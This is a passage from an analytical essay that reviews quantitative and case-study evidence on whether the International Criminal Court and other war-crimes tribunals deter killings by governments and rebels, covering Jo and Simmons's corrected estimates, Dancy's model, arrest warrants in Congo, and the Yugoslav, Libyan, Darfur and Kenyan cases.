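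The formula above converts their coefficients into the percentages below. An asterisk marks estimates that pass the usual 5 percent test.

| Change | Killing by governments | Killing by rebels, original | Killing by rebels, corrected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State ratifies the Rome Statute | −47%* | +33% | +71%* |
| One more ICC action a year, worldwide | −43%* | −17%* | −11% |
| One step of domestic legal reform | −39%* | +15% | −7% |

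The corrected coefficient for ICC actions is −0.113, or about 11 percent less killing by rebels. It is only marginally significant, with a confidence interval from a 20 percent reduction to no change. The coefficient for ratification is 0.534, or about 71 percent more killing, with an interval from 9 to 167 percent more. The evidence that rebels kill more in member states is therefore statistically stronger than the evidence that ICC actions restrain them. Jo and Simmons acknowledge that this runs against what their theory of prosecutorial deterrence predicts.

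Ratification may not have caused the extra killing. A government that faces an exceptionally brutal rebel group has a reason to join the ICC so that the court will pursue the rebels, and in that case the brutality came before ratification. But if selection explains the 71 percent increase, it could also account for much of the 47 percent decrease among governments, because both figures come from the same kind of model and the same group of ratifying states.

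The correction also weakened a finding about secessionist rebels, who want their own state and so need foreign goodwill. They killed 47 percent fewer civilians than other rebels in the original, but 24 percent fewer in the corrected data, a difference that is marginally significant. The estimated increase in restraint among disciplined secessionist groups after the ICC opened was not significant in either version.

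The claimed effects had already shrunk once before publication. The openDemocracy article *To prevent atrocities, count on politics first, law later* describes a working paper in which Jo and Simmons estimated the effect of ratification on government killing at 60 percent and the effect of ICC actions on rebels at 30 percent. The critic called the methods "shaky" and objected to measuring ICC actions for the whole world at once. The estimate for governments has since fallen to 47 percent, and the estimate for rebels to 17 percent and then 11 percent.

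Reviewers have been slow to account for the correction. Three years after it appeared, Ford still put the reduction in rebel killing at about 20 percent and wrote that there were "no empirical studies showing that it increases violence".

### Do wars stop when an autocracy joins?

Simmons and Danner studied whether the fighting stopped, rather than how many civilians were killed. If joining the ICC makes a government's promises believable, its civil wars should pause more often afterward, and the effect should be strongest where domestic courts and parliaments are too weak to make leaders keep their promises.

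A war counted as having ended once it paused for a year. Among the less democratic governments, those that had ratified were almost eight times as likely as those that had not to reach such a pause in any given quarter. Among leaders facing no political constraints, the ratio was 9.5. In more accountable states it was almost exactly 1, meaning no effect, as the theory predicts.

Ratios of eight or nine are large, but they come from very few wars. The first is based on 16 pauses in 28 countries or conflicts, and the second, which is only marginally significant, on 11 pauses in 19. When Simmons and Danner measured accountability by the rule of law instead, the ratio dropped to about 2, and chance could easily have produced it.

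Their results on peace agreements are more consistent. On all three measures of accountability, ratification made an agreement more likely among the least accountable governments. For this analysis they used instrumental variables, one of which was whether a country must amend its constitution before joining the ICC. That is a reasonable choice, since a clause written decades ago has little obvious bearing on whether a president makes peace this year. They also used the number of human rights treaties a country had ratified, which is more doubtful. A government that ratifies many such treaties may already be turning away from violence, in which case the instrument would reintroduce the selection effect it was meant to remove.

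Signing the Rome Statute, which commits a state to very little, had no effect on the chance of peace, and this modestly supports their interpretation. If a general wish to look respectable explained the link between ratification and peace, one would expect signing to predict peace too. A sceptic can answer that signing is easy and only serious reformers go on to ratify.

Weakly governed states that had made crimes against humanity a domestic offence were less likely to reach a peace agreement, whereas Jo and Simmons later found less killing where states had reformed their criminal law. Both findings could be true, since a government might treat civilians better and still find it harder to make peace if its new laws stop it from promising rebels an amnesty.

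Simmons and Danner say they have not shown that the ICC will deter most atrocities. Even if joining the court does cause peace, fear of prison needn't be the reason. On their theory, rebels come to trust the government because its officials now risk prosecution. This works only if the officials fear the court at least a little, or the rebels believe they do.

### Torture, disappearances and political prisoners

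Another way to deal with selection is to compare changes over time. *In the Shadow of the International Criminal Court* (Appel 2018) tested whether leaders of states that ratified the Rome Statute went on to commit fewer human rights abuses. According to Ford, it used difference-in-differences, and its outcome measure combined torture, summary execution, disappearances and political imprisonment.

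In an invented example of the method, members improve from 4.0 to 5.0 after joining, on a scale where higher is better, while non-members improve from 4.5 to 4.7 over the same years. The researcher subtracts the non-members' gain of 0.2 from the members' gain of 1.0 and credits membership with the remaining 0.8. The method removes any fixed difference between the groups, so it doesn't matter that members started lower.

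Appel found that states that ratified the Rome Statute had lower levels of abuse, and the result held across several statistical methods. Ford estimates that the effect is about as large as that of having an independent judiciary. Ratifiers also continued to improve after joining, and improved more than states that did not ratify.

Difference-in-differences is stronger than a plain comparison of members with non-members, but it assumes that the two groups would have changed at the same pace without the treaty. Reforming governments break that assumption because they would have improved faster anyway. The outcome is also hard to interpret, because a single case of torture in a police station is not normally an ICC crime. The court deals with war crimes and with widespread or systematic attacks. If membership reduced ordinary police torture, either fear of prosecution deterred conduct well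 beyond what the court could punish, or membership worked through something other than fear.

James Meernik's 2015 study supports the same conclusion, though with a smaller effect. As Ford describes it, Meernik left out members of the OECD, which are mostly rich countries, because they tend to obey the law anyway. He graded the remaining states' commitment to the ICC by whether they had passed laws to carry out the Rome Statute, granted the court's staff legal privileges and immunities, and refused to sign an agreement with the United States shielding US citizens from the court. More committed states had better human rights records and less internal violence. On average, the effect was a quarter as large as that of the rule of law.

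Meernik's measure distinguishes enthusiastic members from nominal ones, which a yes-or-no variable cannot do. But it probably worsens selection bias, because a government that turns down an American request for the sake of an international court is very likely to care about human rights already.

Ford misleadingly contrasts Meernik's modest figure with Jo and Simmons's results, which he thinks show that the ICC had a larger effect than the rule of law. He compares the coefficient for ratification, a yes-or-no variable, with the coefficient for a single point on a World Bank rule-of-law scale that spans about five points. By Jo and Simmons's estimates, a state that rose two points on that scale would kill 58 percent fewer civilians, compared with 47 percent fewer for a state that ratified.

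### Trials at home

National courts try far more officials for human rights crimes than international courts do. In *Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions for Transitional Countries*, Kim and Sikkink (2010) assembled data on domestic and international prosecutions in 100 countries that had gone through a political transition to test whether prosecutions reduced repression.

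*Explaining the Deterrence Effect of Human Rights Prosecutions* (2009), an earlier version of the study, counts a case as a prosecution even if it ended without a conviction, because arrest, detention and legal bills are punishing in themselves and public figures also lose prestige. Chile's former dictator Augusto Pinochet, for instance, spent years under prosecution in Britain and Chile but was never convicted. Counting such cases fits the evidence that the certainty of punishment deters more than its severity.

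Sikkink and Kim found less repression in countries that had held prosecutions than in those that had not, and still less where prosecutions had accumulated. Countries with more neighbours holding prosecutions were also less repressive. A country's own reforms are a weak explanation for that last result, but they could still account for it, because democracy and reform tend to spread across whole regions at once. Reform could more easily explain the main result. A new government can usually try its predecessor's torturers only if they have lost power, and their loss of power should reduce torture with or without trials.

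Sikkink and Kim's most useful comparison was with truth commissions, official bodies that investigate past abuses but punish nobody and rarely name perpetrators. If fear of punishment were the whole explanation, these commissions should have no effect. They found that commissions too were associated with better human rights practices, and that the association was stronger for prosecutions and a commission together than for either alone. They concluded that punishment and public norms both matter. But governments willing to set up a truth commission may also be the ones willing to stop torturing people. If so, the results for commissions indicate how much of the apparent effect of trials comes from the kind of government that holds them.

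In a follow-up paper, *How Do Human Rights Prosecutions Improve Human Rights after Transition?* (2012), Kim and Sikkink reported that prosecutions were associated with later improvements in human rights whether or not they led to convictions, and that they were especially effective against torture.

### Sexual violence, and the disagreement about rebels

More recent results are less uniform. In *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars*, a December 2025 overview for Just Security, the political scientist Prorok concludes that the ICC deters atrocities on balance, but lists two 2023 studies that qualify this conclusion. Prorok's own research found that the court can lengthen wars.

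One study, by Broache and Juhi Kore, examined sexual violence by government forces in civil wars between 1989 and 2018. Neither ICC jurisdiction nor the court's actions in other countries made a detectable difference. Sexual violence was higher after the ICC intervened directly in a country.

Regression to the mean can't explain that increase, because it would make violence fall after an intervention. Better reporting might explain it, because the arrival of investigators and journalists gives victims someone to tell. Commanders may also find it harder to control rape by their soldiers than deliberate massacres, in which case frightening the commander would do less to prevent it. Either way, a researcher who looks only at killings will miss a crime that the ICC has given a great deal of attention.

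In the other study, McAllister found that the ICC deters rebels better than it deters governments, the reverse of what Jo and Simmons found. The two samples overlap, since both cover countries with internal conflict and take their rebel groups from the same dataset. But McAllister extended the list of rebels beyond 2014, while Jo and Simmons stopped in 2011.

The extra years may matter because during them the ICC convicted Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader, while its case against President Uhuru Kenyatta of Kenya collapsed and its judges acquitted Laurent Gbagbo, the former president of Côte d'Ivoire. Rebels who followed the news would have raised their estimate of the risk, while presidents would have lowered theirs. This is conjecture, but it is consistent with leaders responding to the odds of punishment. It would also mean that neither study measured anything permanent about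 rebels or governments.

Two other studies examine armed groups directly. *Without an army* (2023) reports that armed groups affiliated with people indicted by the ICC went on to commit fewer atrocities, although the court had struggled to obtain convictions. This is surprising because Grono and de Courcy Wheeler had expected little deterrence among leaders already facing prosecution. But indictments tend to follow a group's worst crimes, so some decline was likely even without an indictment.

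The newest estimate is in *Double Bound*, a March 2026 working paper by Kim (not Sikkink's co-author). It uses data on civil wars from 1946 to 2023 and separates rebels' risk of prosecution at home from their risk abroad. Where both risks are high, rebels have no safe country to flee to and no reliable amnesty to negotiate. They fight for longer but treat civilians with more restraint, apparently to avoid attracting further attention. Other combinations of risk can shorten a war while giving rebels a reason to attack civilians for bargaining power before they disarm. If Kim is right, an average effect of prosecution on rebels combines groups that respond in opposite ways, which might help explain why earlier researchers disagreed.

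### Which results survive a change of method

The most common finding is that governments treat civilians better after joining the ICC. Jo and Simmons found this in counts of killings and again after matching, Appel found it in changes in abuse over time, and Meernik found it when comparing states with different levels of commitment to the court. Ford argues that this agreement across datasets and methods makes the conclusion much more persuasive.

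Agreement among the studies is evidence against random error, because separate studies are unlikely to err in the same direction by chance. It is weaker evidence against selection bias. If a government quietly decides to reform and then joins the court, every one of these methods will overstate the court's effect.

There is less evidence that the court's own actions restrain people, but it is better in one respect, because three studies with different weaknesses agree. Two are the worldwide count and the study of indicted leaders' groups. The third, which Ford summarises, is Courtney Hillebrecht's analysis of Libya in 2011. She found that civilian deaths fell after the ICC took action, and fell further as its actions accumulated, even after she adjusted for NATO's bombing, the intensity of the fighting and news coverage. Each study's weakness is serious. The worldwide count may reflect other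 changes over time, the Libyan result may reflect NATO's intervention, and the decline among indicted leaders' groups may be regression to the mean. But no single mistake would produce all three results, so the studies are stronger evidence together than separately. The result for sexual violence is the main evidence against extending this conclusion to every crime.

Many of the more specific claims depend on one model or one dataset, including those about the roles of foreign aid and local campaigners, the eightfold difference in pauses in civil wars, and the 71 percent increase in rebel killing. Whether governments or rebels are easier to deter is unsettled, since the answer changed with the sample. The 47 percent figure is no more secure, since it was 60 percent in a draft and 38 percent in a fuller model. It is more likely than not that the ICC has prevented some killings by governments,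 but the statistics don't show how many, or how often fear of a trial was the reason.

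## Fear of prison, public condemnation and the loss of allies

If the ICC has prevented some killings, the reason could be fear of prison (prosecutorial deterrence), fear of losing allies or legitimacy (social deterrence) or a change in norms (expression). The reason matters to anyone hoping to get the same result elsewhere. The threat of prison requires someone to make arrests, the loss of allies requires allies who care, and condemnation requires an audience that respects the court.

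### What each mechanism predicts

If people fear prison, they should show more restraint as the risk of punishment rises, which happens when a state joins the court, when the prosecutor opens an investigation and when judges convict. This restraint should appear mainly among people the court could try.

Jo and Simmons argue that social deterrence can work even where a trial is very unlikely. If leaders fear losing allies, their restraint should depend on whom they rely on. A rebel leader whose sponsor doesn't mind massacres, for example, should take little notice of a tribunal. Jo and Simmons's results on aid and human rights organisations fit this prediction, though the data may be weak.

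Public condemnation should reach furthest, because people outside the court's jurisdiction can hear it. It should be strongest at the end of a case, when judges explain at length what the accused did and why it was criminal.

These predictions overlap, since a conviction raises the risk of prison, embarrasses allies and condemns the crime. A leader may also fear disgrace for its own sake. In 2017 the Bosnian Croat general Slobodan Praljak heard appeal judges at the Yugoslav tribunal confirm his 20-year sentence, declared that he was not a war criminal and took poison in the courtroom. Dancy sees his death as a protest against the court's condemnation. But someone who avoids a crime because he dreads being called a war criminal is still acting out of fear, so his restraint counts as social deterrence.

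Most of the direct evidence about motives concerns fear of prosecution, and it is anecdotal. In 2002 the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum called together ninety commanders to explain that the ICC might one day prosecute them. Colombia's two main rebel groups wrote internal documents assessing their chances of prosecution. A group has less reason to pretend in such documents than in a public speech, so they are fairly good evidence that its leaders weighed the risk, but they don't show that the groups killed fewer people as a result.

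### Dancy's test of fear against condemnation

Dancy tries to separate the mechanisms statistically. His data cover all countries from 1989 to 2020 (5,409 country-years), and his outcome is the number of civilians whom governments and armed groups intentionally killed. He measures fear by the earlier steps of the legal process: joining the ICC, a preliminary examination, an investigation, the presence of a special tribunal, and the number of trials begun so far. He measures condemnation by sentences. Each convicted person adds from one point (less than a year in prison) to six (life), and the points accumulate over time.

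He estimated three versions of the model. The first counts court activity involving a country and its nationals, the second totals that activity across the country's region, and the third totals it across the world. In the third, Haiti has the same sentence score as Bosnia, although no international court has convicted a Haitian. The table gives the estimated change in civilian deaths per country per year, with an asterisk where the estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

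| Court activity | In the country | Across the region | Worldwide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICC membership | −30 | −0.4 | +1 |
| Preliminary examination | +47 | +6 | +3 |
| ICC investigation | −370* | −8 | +2 |
| Special tribunal in operation | +165* | +14 | −5 |
| Trials so far | −109* | +26 | +65* |
| Sentences so far | −65* | −27* | −58* |

Dancy concludes that courts may frighten people in the country where they are pursuing cases, but that only condemnation has an effect abroad. Sentencing is associated with fewer deaths at every level. Trials are associated with fewer deaths only in the country concerned, and with more deaths worldwide.

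The result for membership is less favourable to the ICC than the 47 percent reduction that Jo and Simmons found. Dancy compares each country mainly with itself at other times, which removes any permanent differences between reformers and other countries. But he also combines killings by governments with killings by rebels, and in the corrected data Jo and Simmons found that ratification was associated with fewer killings by governments and more by rebels. His estimate is also imprecise. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from 74 fewer deaths to 14 more, and the average country has only about 53 deaths a year.

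### Sentences also show that courts convict

Dancy acknowledges that a prison sentence might also frighten people, but he treats it as condemnation for two reasons. Most criminologists say that longer sentences add little to deterrence. Sentences also come too late for offenders to learn much from them about their own risk. Suspects such as the Bosnian Serb leaders Ratko Mladić and Radovan Karadžić began to worry about the Yugoslav tribunal in about 1997, when arrest operations became common, but most convictions came years later.

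The first reason is valid up to a point, but his score measures more than sentence length. Two 15-year sentences add eight points, while one life sentence adds six. The score therefore depends heavily on how many people courts have convicted, which is evidence of how likely punishment is. In an earlier study, King and Meernik found that human rights violations in the former Yugoslavia fell as the tribunal's yearly sentences rose, and they attributed this to the "certainty of apprehension". Dancy used similar measures but drew the opposite conclusion about the mechanism.

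The second reason applies better to the Yugoslav tribunal than to the ICC, which opened in 2002 and convicted nobody until 2012. Before that first conviction, a commander could reasonably doubt that the ICC would ever complete a case, so the conviction gave him new information about his risk.

Another weakness of the worldwide result is that the effects of trials and sentences seem to almost cancel. Dancy uses the logarithm of the number of trials, and the size of his estimates suggests that he did the same with sentences. Otherwise a single 20-year sentence anywhere would prevent almost 290 deaths a year in every country, more than five times the average. If both are natural logarithms, doubling all trials worldwide goes with about 45 more deaths per country, and doubling all sentences goes with about 40 fewer. Doubling both would therefore mean about five more deaths per country. The two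 effects almost cancel at the regional level too.

So the model associates fewer deaths abroad with more international punishment per trial, not with more punishment overall. Punishment per trial rises when fewer cases collapse or end in acquittal. Nagin's chain of probabilities includes the chance of conviction after prosecution, so a person who feared prison would respond to a higher chance of conviction. But punishment per trial also rises over time, because trials finish years after they begin. Any worldwide decline in atrocities during the 2000s could therefore produce the same pattern, and the 5,409 observations contain only 32 different worldwide totals, one for each year.

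Researchers could test Dancy's interpretation more directly by separating the number of convictions from the length of sentences. If longer sentences express stronger condemnation, as he argues, length should matter even when the number of convictions stays the same. They could also compare countries inside and outside the ICC's jurisdiction, because condemnation should deter in both, while fear of the ICC should deter mainly in countries inside it. Until someone runs these tests, the truth commissions that Sikkink and Kim studied are better evidence for changing norms than sentences are, since commissions publicise crimes without sending anyone to prison. Dancy has found that ICC investigations coincide with surges in internet searches for "human rights" in the country concerned. This suggests that people notice the condemnation, though not that commanders accept it.

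### Is the figure of 370 too large?

An ICC investigation is associated with about 370 fewer civilian deaths a year in the country concerned. That is seven times the number in an average country, so a difference this large is possible only because the ICC investigates very violent countries. It may largely reflect how violent those countries were just before the investigation.

In a hypothetical country, armed groups kill 100 civilians a year for seven years and then 1,300 a year for three. The prosecutor opens an investigation, and killings fall back to 100 a year for unrelated reasons. The average was 460 a year before the investigation and is 100 after it, so anyone comparing the country before and after would conclude that the investigation saved 360 lives a year. Dancy adjusts for whether a war is under way, but this removes only part of the problem, because killings can fall sharply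 while a war continues.

Dancy's results are sensitive to timing. He leaves out Rwanda in 1994 because the tribunal was set up just after the deadliest part of the genocide but in the same calendar year, so including that year made international courts appear to cause an enormous amount of killing. Leaving it out was reasonable, since the death toll was about 20 times that of any other episode. But his model keeps cases in which the worst killing came the year before a court stepped in, where the same sequence makes the court look successful. Timing might also explain why special tribunals are associated with more deaths, since the Security Council created the Yugoslav tribunal in the middle of a war.

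Other research on investigations has had mixed results. Dutton and Alleblas found that joining the ICC made little difference to the behaviour of Kenya's security forces, but that repression and killing declined after the court opened an investigation and again once proceedings began. Hillebrecht found in daily data that violence in Libya dropped soon after the court acted, which a slow return to normal would not easily explain. Meernik used the same database and found that deadly repression of human rights protests had increased over time in several countries under investigation. Investigations probably reduce killing in some places, but 370 is not a credible estimate of how much.

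### Warrants and foreign sponsors

A better comparison would pair each group that the court pursued with similar groups that it left alone. *Justice v. The Terminator*, a recent working paper by Jo, Simmons and Park, does this for arrest warrants. They argue that a warrant restrains armed groups whose support is already weak, because it gives foreign governments a reason to stop supporting them and makes it harder for their leaders to travel or find refuge.

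They scored each group's support from 55 pieces of information about foreign sponsors, income from natural resources and ties to civilians. They then examined five groups whose leaders the ICC had sought to arrest: the Lord's Resistance Army, two groups in Congo, Ansar Dine in Mali and the anti-Balaka militias in the Central African Republic. For each one, they looked for groups without a warrant that had been similar over the previous four months, including in how many civilians they killed. As in Appel's study of ratification, the estimate is a difference-in-differences, which here means the change in killing by the group with a warrant minus the average change in its matched groups.

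Groups with weak support killed about nine fewer civilians a month in the first five months, and about 65 fewer over all 13 months. Groups with strong support killed about four more a month at first, and about 26 more in total. An effect of this size is much more believable than one of 370 deaths a year, and matching on recent violence partly corrects for the tendency of killings to fall after a peak. But the matching covers only four months, and over that period a group near the end of an unusually violent year can look much like one that always kills at that rate.

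The bigger problem is that dividing five groups in two leaves at least one average based on no more than two groups. If warrants had no effect and each average were equally likely to be positive or negative, both would still have the signs the theory predicts one time in four. The size of the effects is some further evidence, but Jo and colleagues use 90 percent confidence intervals, a looser standard than usual, and even those are unreliable with so few groups. Hundreds of comparison groups improve the estimate of what would have happened without the warrants, but we still can't tell from them whether a sixth or seventh warrant would work like the first five.

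One of the five cases is also doubtful. The ICC issued its first warrant for the Congolese commander Bosco Ntaganda in August 2006 but kept it secret until April 2008, so it couldn't have frightened him or embarrassed his allies before then. Jo and colleagues nevertheless count his group, the National Congress for the Defence of the People (CNDP), as having a warrant from 2006. They describe the CNDP as a group with strong support, so part of the estimated increase of 26 deaths probably comes from the period when the warrant was secret.

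The evidence that warrants reduced groups' foreign support comes from only two groups, the Lord's Resistance Army and the Democratic Forces for the Liberation of Rwanda (FDLR), a Hutu rebel group in Congo. In the year after the warrants, their foreign-support scores fell by about half a standard deviation relative to similar groups, but the effect had reversed by the fourth year. Income from natural resources fell much less, perhaps because a government can stop sending weapons quickly while smugglers can usually find another buyer. Jo and colleagues write that the FDLR had no apparent state sponsor, so it had little foreign support to lose. The hypothesis is reasonable, but the evidence for it may therefore come mainly from the Lord's Resistance Army.

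### Lubanga's conviction and Ntaganda's surrender

Congo is the best place to observe these mechanisms because the ICC has pursued several rebel leaders there for two decades. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), Ntaganda was chief of military operations from 2002 to 2005 under Thomas Lubanga, whose militia recruited children as young as seven. Ntaganda later took over the CNDP. In 2009 the government made peace with the group, absorbed its fighters into the army and made him a general, apparently on the understanding that it would not arrest him.

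Public condemnation appears not to have restrained Ntaganda's circle after the ICC's first conviction. In March 2012 the court convicted Lubanga of using child soldiers, and it later sentenced him to 14 years. Broache, who interviewed more than 50 current and former members of Congolese armed groups and about 50 officials, activists and journalists, describes the aftermath in OpenGlobalRights' *Beyond deterrence*. Foreign governments and human rights organisations renewed their calls for Ntaganda's arrest, and rumours spread that the UN was preparing to seize him. He met fellow officers and urged a new revolt, apparently in part because he feared arrest. The mutiny became the M23 rebellion, whose fighters killed civilians, raped and looted. Broache's 2016 study, as Dancy summarises it, found that recruitment of children, the crime for which Lubanga had just been convicted, also increased.

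So the conviction did raise Ntaganda's estimate of his risk, as the theory of prosecutorial deterrence predicts. But the crimes in his warrant were already in the past, so he could not reduce that risk by behaving better. Fear instead gave him a reason to use his army to avoid capture.

Jo and Simmons give a different account, in which M23 publicly promised to respect humanitarian law after Lubanga's conviction and appears to have moderated its war crimes. But M23 did not exist until the month after the conviction, so its conduct before and after cannot be compared. *ICC Intervention in the DRC* (Blaisdell 2022) found that arrests and convictions were associated with less killing by Congolese rebels in general. This finding is compatible with Broache's account if the conviction frightened commanders who faced no warrant but cornered the one who did.

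Ntaganda surrendered at the US embassy in Rwanda in March 2013, reportedly because rivals within M23 threatened his life. More than 750 fighters loyal to him fled to Rwanda and over 240 others disarmed. M23 also lost his financial networks and the support of communities in northern Rwanda, where he was born. All of this could have happened without anyone being deterred. Broache attributes the court's contribution to M23's defeat that year mainly to incapacitation and divisions within the group, and he thinks a stronger Congolese army and a new UN combat brigade contributed much more.

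Jo and colleagues tried to measure the effects of these events by projecting earlier trends forward and comparing them with what happened. They estimate that M23 killed about 20 more civilians a month after the ICC issued a second warrant for Ntaganda in July 2012, and about two fewer a month after his surrender. The first estimate is weak because its baseline is the 12 months before the warrant, and M23 existed for only the last three. With that baseline, almost any new rebellion would appear to become more violent. The second estimate is small, and the UN authorised its combat brigade in the same month as the surrender.

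For the FDLR, they estimate that the 2010 warrant for its executive secretary, Callixte Mbarushimana, saved about 35 lives. That projection depends on a peak in killing in April 2009, just after a joint offensive by the Congolese and Rwandan armies. Mbarushimana's arrest in France removed no commander from the battlefield, and ICC judges later refused to send the case to trial. The arrest may still have frightened or disrupted the group, but killing would ordinarily have declined after the offensive anyway.

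Pressure on Rwanda, M23's sponsor, may have mattered more than either warrant. The United States and European donors cut aid to Rwanda in 2012 because it backed the group. M23 revived in 2021, two years after the ICC convicted Ntaganda. Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that M23 and the Rwandan army had indiscriminately shelled displacement camps near Goma, and that the ICC prosecutor had committed to investigating all sides. Jo and colleagues write that donors made no comparable effort this time to make Rwanda withdraw its support. M23's return with the same sponsor is better evidence for the effect of losing allies than the statistics on two groups, although in 2013 M23 was also fighting a UN brigade with orders to attack it.

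## Credibility and the power to arrest

How much a leader fears a court depends partly on who could arrest him and whether he thinks they will. A leader who loses a foreign sponsor may also lose protection from arrest. While Rwanda backs M23, for instance, few police forces can reach the group's commanders.

Enforcement capacity is the practical ability to gather evidence, arrest suspects, try them and carry out a sentence, and it depends on police, armies and budgets. Credibility is the threatened person's belief about how likely the court is to carry out its threat. When a leader weighs p × C against G, only his own estimate of p affects his decision, and that estimate may be badly wrong.

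A threat of prosecution can be credible without the power to arrest, and that power does not always make the threat credible. In 1996 NATO had troops in Bosnia with the authority to arrest the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, yet he stayed in power for months and evidently did not expect them to use it. The Afghan warlord Dostum, by contrast, took the threat seriously enough to warn his commanders about the ICC in 2002, when Afghanistan had not yet joined the court. The ICC had no prosecutor until the following year.

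### The Yugoslav tribunal before and after the first arrests

In *Justice, Peace and Deterrence in the former Yugoslavia*, Vinjamuri (2013) blames the tribunal's early weakness on the governments that created it. In 1992 the UN set up a commission to investigate crimes in the Yugoslav wars. Its chairman, Cherif Bassiouni, said Britain gave it almost no information. He also accused the European peace negotiator David Owen of obstructing it because Owen's strategy depended on treating Serbs, Croats and Muslims as equally guilty.

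The Security Council founded the tribunal in 1993, when Western governments were refusing to intervene by force. In The International Security Podcast's *Deterring Wartime Atrocities and the Yugoslav Tribunal* (2020), the political scientist Jacqueline McAllister says it began with no headquarters or staff, and that Madeleine Albright, the US ambassador to the UN, sent it lawyers and computers. The tribunal did not hear its first case until 1996.

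The Srebrenica massacre of July 1995, which killed more than 8,000 people, is poor evidence that tribunals cannot deter, although sceptics often cite it as proof. The killers had little reason to expect a trial, because the tribunal had not yet tried anyone, no army was willing to make arrests for it, and it indicted Karadžić and his general Ratko Mladić only after the massacre.

NATO troops entered Bosnia after the war with a policy of leaving suspects alone, because their governments feared that arrests would restart the fighting. The policy changed in the summer of 1997. General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe during the Kosovo war, told the podcast that the tribunal supplied names and NATO combined personal, financial and intelligence information to find the suspects. In his account, mid-level commanders had considered NATO powerful but unlikely to interfere with them,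 and the arrests changed their minds. Clark has an interest in crediting the arrests, but McAllister's interviews also point to 1997 as the turning point, especially for senior figures.

The tribunal's output grew too. Dutton and Alleblas's *Unpacking the Deterrent Effect of the International Criminal Court* cites figures showing that indictments rose from 91 in the first six years to 161 by 2016, and the number of people sentenced rose from six to 83.

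Even so, the arrests in Bosnia did not stop Serbian forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo in 1998 and 1999. Serb veterans told McAllister that they had known about the tribunal but thought, correctly while the war lasted, that NATO would not arrest them inside Yugoslavia, which then included Kosovo.

Their superiors worried more, but mainly about evidence. Clark says that NATO photographed a mass grave in western Kosovo and then learned that Serbian forces were trying to move and conceal it. The forces drove some of the bodies to Serbia, where one truck ran into a river. A local police chief found the bodies inside. By hiding bodies, leaders can reduce their chance of punishment without giving up whatever the killing was meant to achieve. A threat of prosecution can thus be credible enough to change what leaders do with the evidence without preventing any killings.

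The tribunal indicted the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević in May 1999, weeks before the Kosovo war ended and too late to deter most of the war's crimes. McAllister's *Bending the Arc* describes how, after he lost power in 2000, the United States made aid depend on cooperation with the tribunal, and Serbia's prime minister handed him over days before an aid conference. Serbia arrested Karadžić in 2008 and Mladić in 2011 because it wanted to join the European Union. The tribunal never had its own police force, so it relied for arrests first on NATO's soldiers and later on Western money and the prospect of EU membership.

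### McAllister's three conditions

McAllister argues that a tribunal is most likely to deter atrocities during a civil war under three conditions:

1. Prosecutors have enough outside support to pursue suspects.
2. The fighters rely on liberal constituencies, meaning supporters who would abandon them over atrocities.
3. The fighters have a centralised command, so that leaders who want to comply can make their troops obey.

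She says most earlier work considered only the first. She tested her argument by comparing the wars of the former Yugoslavia and interviewing veterans about what they had known and feared.

| War | Power to arrest at the time | What fighters believed | Deterrence found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Croatia, 1991–95 | None | The tribunal could not pursue them | No |
| Bosnia, 1992–95 | None | The tribunal could not pursue them | No |
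| Kosovo, 1998–99 | In Bosnia, but not in Kosovo or Serbia | They were safe if they stayed in Yugoslavia | No |
| Macedonia, 2001 | Tribunal staff present early, with NATO's support | Some seriously feared prosecution | Yes |

The Macedonian war was a small conflict over the position of ethnic Albanians in the state. The fighting was at its height just after Serbia handed over Milošević. McAllister found that fear of a war crimes charge kept some combatants from doing things she thinks they wanted to do.

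Even there, deterrence was incomplete. Macedonian forces committed serious abuses in the village of Ljuboten while the interior minister, Ljube Boškoski, was present. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covers conflicts, people in the capital's cafés were soon saying that the culprits might end up in The Hague. Boškoski said he feared only his own people's tribunal. The international tribunal in The Hague later acquitted him and convicted a police officer.

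One success among four wars is too little evidence to establish that all three conditions are necessary. Macedonia's war was also the last and least violent of the four, and McAllister attributes much of the deterrent effect to its low intensity. Leaders in such a war probably have less to gain from massacres, so a smaller threat should be enough to deter them. Kosovo provides better evidence on whether arrests matter. NATO was already seizing suspects elsewhere, but the veterans said they ignored the tribunal because it could not reach them at home.

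### Libya and Darfur

Researchers have studied the ICC's involvement in Libya and in Sudan's Darfur region day by day, which makes it easier to see whether violence changed soon after the court acted.

*The Deterrent Effects of the International Criminal Court* (Hillebrecht, 2016) found declines in violence in Libya. According to Just Security, these declines followed press releases as well as the opening of the investigation and the requests for warrants.

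If a press release from the court changed officers' conduct, that would be a clear case of credibility deterring people without the power to arrest them. But Muammar Gaddafi's officers had unusual reasons to take the court seriously. The Security Council had voted unanimously to refer Libya to it, and from March NATO was bombing their army. An officer who expected the regime to fall could also expect to lose its protection. Hillebrecht adjusts for the bombing, but that adjustment cannot capture what officers expected to happen later. The same announcement might not deter anyone in a country whose government looked secure.

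The results from Darfur are less uniform. Hörtnagl (2021), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocities?*, summarises a prize-winning master's dissertation on six ICC actions between 2005 and 2012. He estimated civilian deaths in the 90 days after each action, adjusting for news coverage and conflict intensity. The Security Council's referral was associated with a threefold fall in deaths. The first arrest warrants, for the minister Ahmad Harun and the militia leader Ali Kushayb, were associated with a more than fivefold rise.

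Hörtnagl attributes the fall in deaths partly to early international willingness to prosecute Omar al-Bashir's government. By the time the ICC issued its warrants, Sudan was refusing to cooperate and China was prepared to veto any intervention. This fits the idea that a court's threat is only as credible as the states backing it. But each estimate depends on a single 90-day period, when an offensive could easily have begun or ended for other reasons. Deaths also fell after later ICC actions, even though al-Bashir still had his protectors.

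### Kenya takes the court seriously, for a while

Kenya joined the ICC in 2005. Two years later, politicians organised ethnic violence after a disputed presidential election, and more than 1,000 people died. In 2015, Dutton, Alleblas and two colleagues interviewed 25 well-informed Kenyans in Nairobi to find out how seriously the country's leaders had taken the court.

Kenyan politicians hardly took the International Criminal Court seriously at first. Several interviewees, including former government advisers, said the politicians who ratified the Rome Statute did not realise that they themselves could be tried in The Hague. Others described ratification as a way to look progressive and attract donors. Kenya received about $3 billion in aid between 2005 and 2007, so reliance on foreign donors did not restrain its politicians either.

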